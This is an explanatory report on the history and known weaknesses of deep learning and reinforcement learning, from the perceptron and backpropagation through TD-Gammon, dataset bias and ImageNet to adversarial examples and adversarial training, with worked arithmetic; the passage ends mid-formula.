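# Bursts of progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the known weaknesses of the methods

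## How the methods learn, and what it means to call them brittle, data-hungry or shallow

Deep learning is a family of methods by which a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A deep-learning system is a network with many layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these numbers repeatedly to reduce the network's errors. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act and strengthening the behaviour that earns reward. Researchers often combine the two. Most of the best-known results in artificial intelligence since 2012 come from one or both, including programs that recognise objects in photographs, beat the strongest human players at Go, and answer questions in ordinary language.

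Progress with these methods has been uneven. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, described the start of the current era in a 2019 interview, Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*. He said that people had tried for decades to make deep networks work, and suddenly succeeded in 2012 with cheaper data and graphics processors designed for video games. François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras, recalled in *The limitations of deep learning* that ten years earlier nobody had expected such simple models to achieve such results on machine perception. In this report, a burst of progress is a jump, or a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, on a measure that had been improving slowly. A new record that continues the old trend does not count, and neither does a surge of investment or publicity.

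In the same interview, Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks discussed three faults of deep learning, that it is brittle, greedy and shallow. Telling these faults apart requires some knowledge of how the methods learn.

### Learning from labelled examples

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) begins with the example of a phone that has to react when somebody says "Alexa". The microphone takes about 44,000 measurements every second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably determines from those numbers whether the word was spoken. People recognise the word easily, though, so they can collect recordings and mark whether each one contains it. Supervised learning is training on such pairs of inputs and correct answers, which are called labels.

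A network for this job takes in the sound as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible answer. The parameters start as random numbers, so an untrained network's answers are useless.

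To improve a model, developers need a number that measures how bad its answers are, called the loss. Lower is better. When the task is to predict a quantity, the usual loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. When the task is to pick a category, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 in one case and 0.5 in another, the losses are 2.30 and 0.69, and their average is 1.50. The number of mistakes would make a poor loss because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter.

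Gradient descent supplies the movement. For each parameter, the algorithm works out whether the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger, and then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In one line:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L (the gradient) for the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and η for a small number that sets the step size.

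An example with one parameter shows the arithmetic. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a contractor who bills $350 for three hours and $250 for two, which implies $100 an hour plus a fixed $50. Suppose a model already has the fixed charge right and only has to learn the hourly rate, starting from $80. For the two-hour job it predicts $210, which is $40 too low, so the squared error is 1,600. The slope of that error with respect to the hourly rate is −160, and with η at 0.1 the update raises the rate by 16, to $96. The next update gives $99.20 and the one after that $99.84. Each update removes most of the remaining error. With η at 0.3, each update would overshoot by more than the last, and the rate would never settle.

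Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and backpropagation computes all the slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers. Using the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so developers compute the slopes on a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. It works because steps based on random samples still go downhill on average, as *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) explains.

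### Learning from reward

In RL, a program called the agent learns by acting, without a list of correct answers. At each step the agent is in some state (the position on a chessboard, say), takes an action (a move) and receives a number, the reward. The action leads to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each available action.

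A good policy has to earn reward over time, including reward that arrives late. The standard objective is therefore a discounted sum, which *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) writes, counting from time t, as

R(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 discounted by γ¹⁰⁰ adds about 0.37 to the sum when γ is 0.99, but less than 0.00003 when γ is 0.9. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum. In deep RL the policy is typically a neural network, as *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* notes, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that lead to high returns more probable.

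Two recurring problems make reinforcement learning harder than supervised learning. If a chess program is rewarded only at the end of the game, the training algorithm has to distribute the credit over forty moves, most of which may have had little to do with the result. The agent also generates its own training data, so a policy that never tries a move yields no evidence about it, and every update to the policy changes which positions come up next.

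### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers can train a network from random parameters for each new task, but a pretrained model is often a better starting point. Pretraining is a first, large stage of training on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can use the same update rule as pretraining, but it starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones. For example, a hospital might take a network pretrained on millions of everyday photographs and fine-tune it on a few thousand X-rays. Reusing what a model learned from one task or dataset on another is called transfer learning.

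Language models are pretrained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token of a text, "cat" a probability of 0.2 after "The", and "sat" a probability of 0.5 after "The cat". The loss at each position is the cross-entropy described earlier, so the losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.69, and their average is about 1.5. Spreading probability evenly over four or five tokens at each position would give about the same loss. If an update raises the probability of "cat" to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the average falls to 1.3.

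The text itself contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it. This is a large part of why pretraining can use so much data. The pretraining loss is the average loss on text that was not in the training data. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict this loss from the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power.

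A language model also fits the description of an RL agent. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. Developers can therefore follow pretraining with RL if they have a way to turn a finished answer into a reward.

### What a test score promises

A program that memorises every training image and its label will make no errors on those images but can only guess the label of a new one. Developers want generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the training data, and they measure it on a test set that they keep out of training.

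A classifier's true error is its average error over the whole distribution, meaning the range of cases that can occur and how often each occurs. Nobody can observe the true error, but the error on n test cases drawn at random from the distribution estimates it with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). From this, *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A stricter formula that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation gives roughly 15,000.

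These figures hold for one classifier and one test. With twenty classifiers on the same test set, the chance that at least one score misleads would be about 64% if the scores were independent. The risk grows when developers look at one model's score before designing the next. Practitioners still rely on the test set because theory is not much of a substitute. The mathematical guarantees that apply before any test would require perhaps trillions of examples for a deep network, while in practice such networks often generalise well from thousands.

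A test score estimates a model's error only on the distribution that the test cases came from. Developers commonly split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, which makes the two alike by construction. They then assume that the data the model is used on will come from the same distribution. When that data differs from the training data, which is called distribution shift, a low test error no longer guarantees a low error in use.

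Any guarantee about a classifier's accuracy on shifted data depends on an assumption about how the data shifted. The textbook argues this with an example more extreme than most real shifts. A classifier is trained to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and there are two possible futures, one in which the labels keep their meaning and one in which "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The training data and the test pictures are the same in both, so training produces the same classifier. If its error is 2% in the first future, it is 98% in the second, and nothing in the data could show in advance which future will occur.

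The most studied assumption, called covariate shift, is that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Developers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. But if some cases in use had no chance of appearing in training, they would need infinite weight and the correction fails, as when a model trained only on photographs is used on cartoons.

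*Dive into Deep Learning* also reports the real case of a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but samples from healthy men of the same age were hard to get, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, and a test set drawn from the same groups would have shown the same accuracy. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, none of which would have separated the sick from the healthy among real patients.

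### Four complaints

Critics of deep learning often treat several complaints as one. For example, *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) discusses tests with slightly altered inputs under limited transfer. It helps to ask what experiment would settle each complaint.

"Brittle" mostly means poor robustness. Researchers test for it by altering an input that the system handles correctly, without changing the right answer, and checking whether the output changes. Brooks gave the example of a stop sign with a few pieces of electrical tape at critical positions. A person still recognizes the stop sign, but Brooks said the algorithms in self-driving cars will classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign.

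A system generalises poorly when it does badly on kinds of case that its training data did not cover, such as cartoon cats after training on photographs, even if nobody has tampered with the input. Experiments measure this by comparing its scores on new and familiar kinds of case. Some researchers use "robustness" for this kind of generalisation as well as for resistance to tampering, but success at one does not imply success at the other. Guarantees of robustness usually depend on a specified set of permitted changes to the input, and Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural distribution shift may not fit that set. In some cases the two overlap. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), training a model to withstand a whole set of distributions also limits its loss on new data, provided that the true distribution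 belongs to the set.

"Greedy" and "data-hungry" mean that a method has low sample efficiency, so it needs a great many examples or trials to reach a given level of performance. Marcus gave the example of a translation technique that works for English and French, where the Canadian parliament supplies a huge body of parallel text, but fails for English and Swahili without a comparable body. A natural way to measure data efficiency is to plot performance against the size of the training set. *Measuring the data efficiency of deep learning methods* plots such curves and separately varies how the training data relate to the test data, which distinguishes the effect of having too few examples from the effect of testing on a different kind of example.

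Some of the hunger belongs to the problem, whatever the method. For RL in an environment with a finite number of states and actions, *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* gives a lower bound on the trials that any algorithm needs in the worst case in order to estimate the value of every action to within an error ε. The bound grows in proportion to

(number of states × number of actions) / (ε² (1 − γ)³)

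Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, multiplies this figure by a thousand. Practical systems need not face the worst case, and a neural network can share what it learns between similar states. The amount of data an algorithm needs should be compared with what another method, or a person, needs for the same task, because a large amount alone does not prove that the algorithm is bad.

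Critics call even a hundred-layer network "shallow" if what it learned on one task is of little use on another. Marcus's explanation was that the system learns which things tend to occur together but not why, so its statistics become a poor guide when circumstances change. "Shallow" is the most confusing of the three words because "deep" refers to the number of layers. Brooks noted that networks had three layers in the 1980s, then a dozen, and sometimes a hundred or more by the time he spoke, and that people hear "deep" and think of deep thought.

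Researchers can test whether a model transfers what it has learned by giving it a new task without further training, or by training it further first and measuring how much the earlier learning helped. The two tests can give different results. According to Arizona State University teaching slides on Marcus's critique (2022), certain networks, especially those for images, do transfer their learning when developers train them further in a new domain, but this is not the kind of transfer Marcus has in mind. Success after fine-tuning is therefore evidence against the claim that nothing carries over, but it doesn't show whether the model could have handled the new task without further training.

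## Before 2012: methods that waited for data and computing power

Most of the ideas behind the successes of 2012 were already more than twenty years old. Researchers had designed learning networks since the 1950s and trained networks with several layers since the 1980s. In the early 1990s, a network learned backgammon by playing against itself and became good enough to compete with the best human players. Progress stalled after each of these advances, for different reasons.

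### The perceptron and its limit

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a machine that learns to recognise patterns by changing the strength of its connections. Light falls on a "retina" of sensory points, each on or off. Each association unit receives signals from a random set of these points, some adding to its total and some subtracting from it, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Response units then add up the signals from the association units, and the response with the largest total suppresses the others. Learning changes only how much each association unit counts in this last sum, while the connections from the retina to the association units stay fixed.

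The part of a perceptron that learns is therefore a weighted vote. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a vote cannot compute some simple functions. The usual example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t can't be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also outputs 1 for (1, 1), when it should output 0. No combination of weights and threshold computes XOR, so more training cannot help.

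A network with a middle layer can compute XOR. One middle unit fires if at least one input is 1, and another fires only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1). A perceptron could compute XOR if its fixed wiring happened to include two such units, but its learning rule could not create them.

### Backpropagation

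The difficulty in training middle units is that the task specifies what the output should be and leaves open what the middle units should do. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that gradient descent can settle this. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error E. Write xⱼ for the total input to unit j, yⱼ for its output, and wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. The slopes are then

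∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

At the output layer, the first line turns the slope for a unit's output into the slope for its input, and the second gives the slope for each weight leading into the unit. The third line gives the slope for the outputs one layer down, where the first line applies again.

One of their tests was to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. With only two inputs this is XOR with the answers reversed, so a network without a middle layer can't do it. A network with two middle units learned the task in 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, which left no new patterns for testing generalisation. In another experiment, a larger network trained on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then got the other four right. Its middle units had learned to encode a person's nationality,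 generation and branch of the family, none of which were given in the inputs. The experiment showed that a network could build useful features that nobody had designed, although four test cases are very few.

Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with independently finding variants of backpropagation, and Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces earlier versions to 1963 and 1976. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. Fukushima and Miyake had published the convolutional design in 1982. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a stroke detector learned in one corner works across the whole image. On an image of 16 by 16 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel has 256 weights, while a 5-by-5 grid has 25. A network with fewer weights can learn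 from fewer labelled examples.

### Catastrophic interference

Also in 1989, McCloskey and Cohen reported that backpropagation networks could forget surprisingly fast. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. A network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 6, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its score on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after fifteen. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

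The measure was strict, because an answer counted as forgotten if any output unit was too far from its old value. Other researchers measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks often relearned it very quickly, so some of the earlier learning must have survived, although later work found cases where it had not.

French traces the problem to the networks' use of one set of weights to store everything. This sharing lets a network apply what it learns about one case to similar cases, but it also means that changing the weights for new material disturbs the old. Most early remedies reduced the overlap in how material was stored, for example by letting only a few middle units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well. Pretraining worked better when the material was highly regular. McRae and Hetherington found that if a network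 had first learned a random sample of such material, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. Present systems still forget, and researchers now study the problem in far larger networks.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program, Neurogammon, by supervised training on expert games, then used reinforcement learning for its successor, TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains how the successor's network learned by playing both sides of the board. The network estimated the expected outcome of every position a legal move could reach, and the program chose the move with the best estimate for the side to play.

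A backgammon game usually lasts fifty or sixty moves, and temporal-difference learning distributes the credit for the result by comparing each prediction with the next one. After each move, the weights w change by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the prediction at move t, α is the step size, and the sum runs over all positions so far. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then 60% one move later, the update raises the estimate for the earlier position. It also raises the estimates for positions before that, by amounts that shrink with λ. When λ is 0.7, a position three moves further back counts about a third as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

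The first games, between two sides that moved at random, sometimes lasted thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. The best network given only the raw board reached about the level of Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon. The stronger program that became famous used both these features and self-play.

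In 1991 this program lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version, with more training and a short look ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games, and the next lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Luck with the dice strongly affects results over so few games, and the change in how experts played is better evidence of the program's strength. For thirty years nearly all of them had answered certain opening rolls with the same move. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another, and after the new move had some success in tournaments, the old one virtually disappeared from competition.

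Pollack and Blair, computer scientists at Brandeis University, observed that TD-Gammon had not led to similar breakthroughs in other applications or even other games. Tesauro had already suggested why backgammon suited TD-Gammon's method. The dice push self-play into a wide range of positions, whereas a program that plays itself at chess or Go may see only a narrow range and settle on a bad strategy that works against itself. Backgammon games also end even when both sides play at random, so the network always receives a result to learn from. And a small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, which makes that chance easier to learn than in a game where a difference of one square can decide the result.

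Pollack and Blair (1998) tested this explanation in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* by training a network without temporal-difference learning. They altered the network's weights at random, played the altered copy against the original, and moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won enough games. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against the benchmark program Pubeval. They concluded that the game and the self-play had contributed more than the learning method.

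Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied that his 1992 network with the same number of middle units won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated that the gap was about as large as the one between an average human player and a world-class one. When he repeated the experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network computed little more than a weighted sum. The learning method clearly mattered for strong play, but a crude method had still done surprisingly well, so success at backgammon was a poor guide to results in chess or Go.

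### Small datasets and dataset bias

Around 2010, image recognition relied mainly on methods other than deep learning. A typical system described each picture by features that researchers had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, then learned to tell the classes apart. Because the features were already designed, the system had to learn only the boundary from examples, which helped when examples were few.

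In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) compared six image collections in active use. They trained each car classifier on only 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, because some of the collections were too small for more. They also thought that data often deserved more credit than algorithms. In their account, neural networks had been central to the first breakthrough in face detection, but very different techniques later did about as well, and the training data had mattered more.

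Their main experiment was to train a classifier on one collection and test it on the others. They scored it by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. For cars, the average score was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The gap was widest for Caltech-101, whose pictures mostly show a single object in the centre.

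| Collection used for training | Score on its own test pictures | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |

Much of the 96.9 must have come from features peculiar to the Caltech collection, rather than from its pictures being easier, because classifiers trained on the other five collections averaged only 39.4 on the same pictures.

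Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to guess which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Even with pictures cropped to show only a car, a classifier picked the right collection out of five 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech's cars mostly appeared from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

None of these classifiers was a deep network, so the methods that deep learning replaced already had a weakness that critics later associated with deep learning. Researchers responded by building larger and more varied datasets. According to *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), these datasets helped drive progress in deep learning, while newer networks also became better at finding patterns in data, including the biases.

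### Deep networks and the hardware lottery

Adding layers to a network caused the vanishing gradient problem, which follows from the backpropagation equations. Each layer multiplies the slope by y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1 and the signal follows a single path, ten layers shrink the slope by a factor of about a million or more, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Large weights don't reliably fix this, because they tend to push y towards 0 or 1, where y(1 − y) is close to zero.

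Slow processors made deep networks even harder to train. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that they were the main reason deep networks took so long to succeed. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is good at long sequences of varied instructions but loses time moving data to and from memory, while a graphics processor does many simple multiplications at once. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on graphics processors. According to Hooker, a Google system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats in 2012, and a year later another system did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

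She calls this pattern the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s also suited logic programming, and the few chips made for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market.

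There are good arguments against treating hardware as the main cause. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her comparison also suggests that ordinary processors made deep networks very expensive rather than impossible. TD-Gammon doesn't fit the pattern well either. It ran on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, as Tech Monitor reported, and Tesauro and his critics explained its isolation mostly by features of backgammon.

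The word "lottery" also understates how much influence researchers have. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can influence hardware design and write algorithms for new kinds of machine before these are widely available. The graphics processor was a lucky find because its makers had other uses in mind, but researchers still had to adapt their programs to it.

The argument is more persuasive about ideas that don't fit the current machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes how hardware that speeds up one approach can delay another. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for multiplying tables of numbers. Nobody knows whether it would have done better on chips designed for it.

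In the history of deep learning itself, we can't separate the effect of hardware from that of data. AlexNet, whose 2012 image recognition result convinced much of the field, used graphics processors and far more labelled images than earlier researchers had, so its success is evidence that both mattered.

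## 2012 to 2019: the advance in image recognition, and adversarial examples

AlexNet became known through a public contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. From 2010 the organisers gave all teams the same 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and scored them on the same hidden test pictures. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that paid online workers had sorted into more than 20,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

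### AlexNet's win in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Some tables give 16.4%, the error of the team's entry that used only the contest's training images.

The winning error in 2010 was 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2012, the best entry without a deep network had an error only two points lower, while AlexNet's was more than ten points lower still. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point. Systems built on hand-designed features and support vector machines continued to perform strongly until 2014, but they no longer won.

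The network had about 60 million parameters, in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Each picture entered as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that this design closely resembles LeNet, the family of digit-reading networks that LeCun had begun in 1989. The main difference was the means of training.

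A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise a small dataset. ImageNet supplied about 1,200 pictures per category, whereas Torralba and Efros had trained each of their car classifiers on 500 pictures of cars. The team split the network between two graphics processors for training because it did not fit in the memory of one.

Rectified linear units made the layers easier to train. Each unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. Active units therefore don't shrink the learning signal, unlike the S-shaped curves used in the 1980s, although the weights between units can still shrink it.

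To reduce memorisation, dropout switches off a random half of the units in the large fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters, at each training step. A unit then can't depend on one particular other unit to correct its mistakes, and has to learn something useful in many combinations. All the units are active at test time. According to the textbook, dropout improved accuracy and rectified units made training easier, but the contest scored only the combination of methods, so its result can't show how many of the eleven points came from each.

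### The error falls below the human figure

GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%, and ResNet, a residual network, won in 2015 with 3.57%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task.

Residual networks made it practical to train far more layers. In a plain network, each group of layers replaces its input x with something new. In a residual network the group computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the input:

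y = x + F(x)

The slope of y with respect to x is 1 plus the slope of F. Even if the slope of F is close to zero, the learning signal passes back through the addition almost unchanged, so it can reach the early layers of a 152-layer network like the 2015 winner. Extra layers also do less harm, because an unneeded group of layers only has to learn a correction of zero.

The 2015 system did better than a person at one task, sorting a single collection of photographs into 1,000 fixed categories, some of which differ only by breed of dog. Some people called this result superhuman. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

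Error rates don't measure how much computation a network needs to achieve them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations that later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was 79.1% in their own training run. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which amounts to halving the compute every 16 months. Over the same seven years, the original Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

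EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half the arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took over two and a half times as much arithmetic, so the net saving was only about fourfold. Hernandez and Brown attribute the efficiency gains to residual connections, sparser connections between units, automated search for designs, better-chosen network sizes, and batch normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer on a steady scale during training. They ran few experiments to separate these causes and relied largely on the network designers' claims.

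The 44-fold figure depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often raised the measured gains of later networks by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown still think that 44 underestimates progress, because it leaves out how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet. Their measurement therefore excludes the jump of 2012 and covers only the improvement that followed, which was fairly steady. The compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of a 50-layer residual network halved about every 17 months.

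### The discovery of adversarial examples

While errors on the contest were still falling, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a strange weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They kept a trained network's parameters fixed and used backpropagation to change the picture, whereas training uses it to change the parameters.

For a picture x that the network classified correctly, they chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. Finding the very smallest change is too hard, so they searched for an r that minimises

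c |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The number c sets the penalty for a large change, and they adjusted it until the result was as small as they could make it.

The search succeeded on every picture tested, with AlexNet and with quite different networks. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich", though each looked the same as the original. The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

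Random changes of this size do almost nothing. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they targeted to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but a network still got 51% of them right. The networks were therefore extremely sensitive to a few kinds of change that random noise almost never produces, rather than to change in general.

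The altered pictures also caused errors in other networks. Digits altered against a network with two middle layers of 200 units caused errors in 20.3% of cases in a network with layers of 100 units. Digits altered against the smaller network caused errors in 6.6% of cases in the larger one. Random noise larger than the alterations caused no errors in either network. Some altered digits even caused errors in networks trained on a separate set of digits. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target network, since examples made on a substitute sometimes work.

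### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to these examples because they are too close to linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of possible images, and others had suspected that the networks were too irregular.

The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. A change η to the picture changes the score by w · η. Suppose no single input may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε:

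η = ε sign(w)

Every small change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the score changes by εmn in total, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average absolute value of the weights, and n is the number of inputs.

With AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per input, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

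If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and if all the weights are the same size it is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as the random change, though both alter every input by the same invisible amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, a score of 3 means a probability of 95%. The aligned change lowers the score to −2.9, or a probability of 5%, while the random change leaves the probability at 95%.

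Deep networks are not linear overall, but rectified units make them linear in pieces. If the slopes don't change much in the neighbourhood of a picture, the same trick should work with the gradient in place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss for the picture x with correct label y. The gradient here gives the slope of J for each input, not for each parameter, and one backward pass through the network computes it without any search.

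This quick attack, with a change of 0.25 per pixel, made one network misclassify 89.4% of pictures of digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see the change but can still read the digits easily. A combination of twelve networks did no better. The attack also raised the error of a plain linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, so the weakness is not peculiar to deep learning. The linear account also helps to explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If different networks learn similar weights from similar data, a change aligned with one set of weights will be roughly aligned with the others.

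However, the explanation can't be right in its strict form. A network of rectified units divides the space of possible pictures into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version and found that the two lay in different regions. The line also crossed between regions more often than lines in random directions did, the opposite of what the strict explanation predicts.

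*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step attack produced an error of about 63–69% on ImageNet for changes from 2 to 32 brightness steps. In a linear model, a change sixteen times larger would move the score sixteen times as far and should cause many more errors. The slope at the original picture evidently predicts the score well for small changes and less well for larger ones. That is accurate enough for the attack to work, and many small aligned changes still add up to a large change in the score, but the networks are not simply linear.

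### Training against an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also added adversarial examples, with the correct labels, to the training data. This lowered the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate on attacked digits at 86–90%, because noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

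A defence against one quick attack may fail against a more thorough one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined the goal in terms of every change an attacker is allowed to make:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for example all those that alter no colour value by more than 8/255. The inner maximum finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. If the worst-case loss for a picture is small enough, no allowed change can alter the label the model gives it.

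Nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking the sign-of-the-gradient step many times, with a small step size α:

x ← Π( x + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

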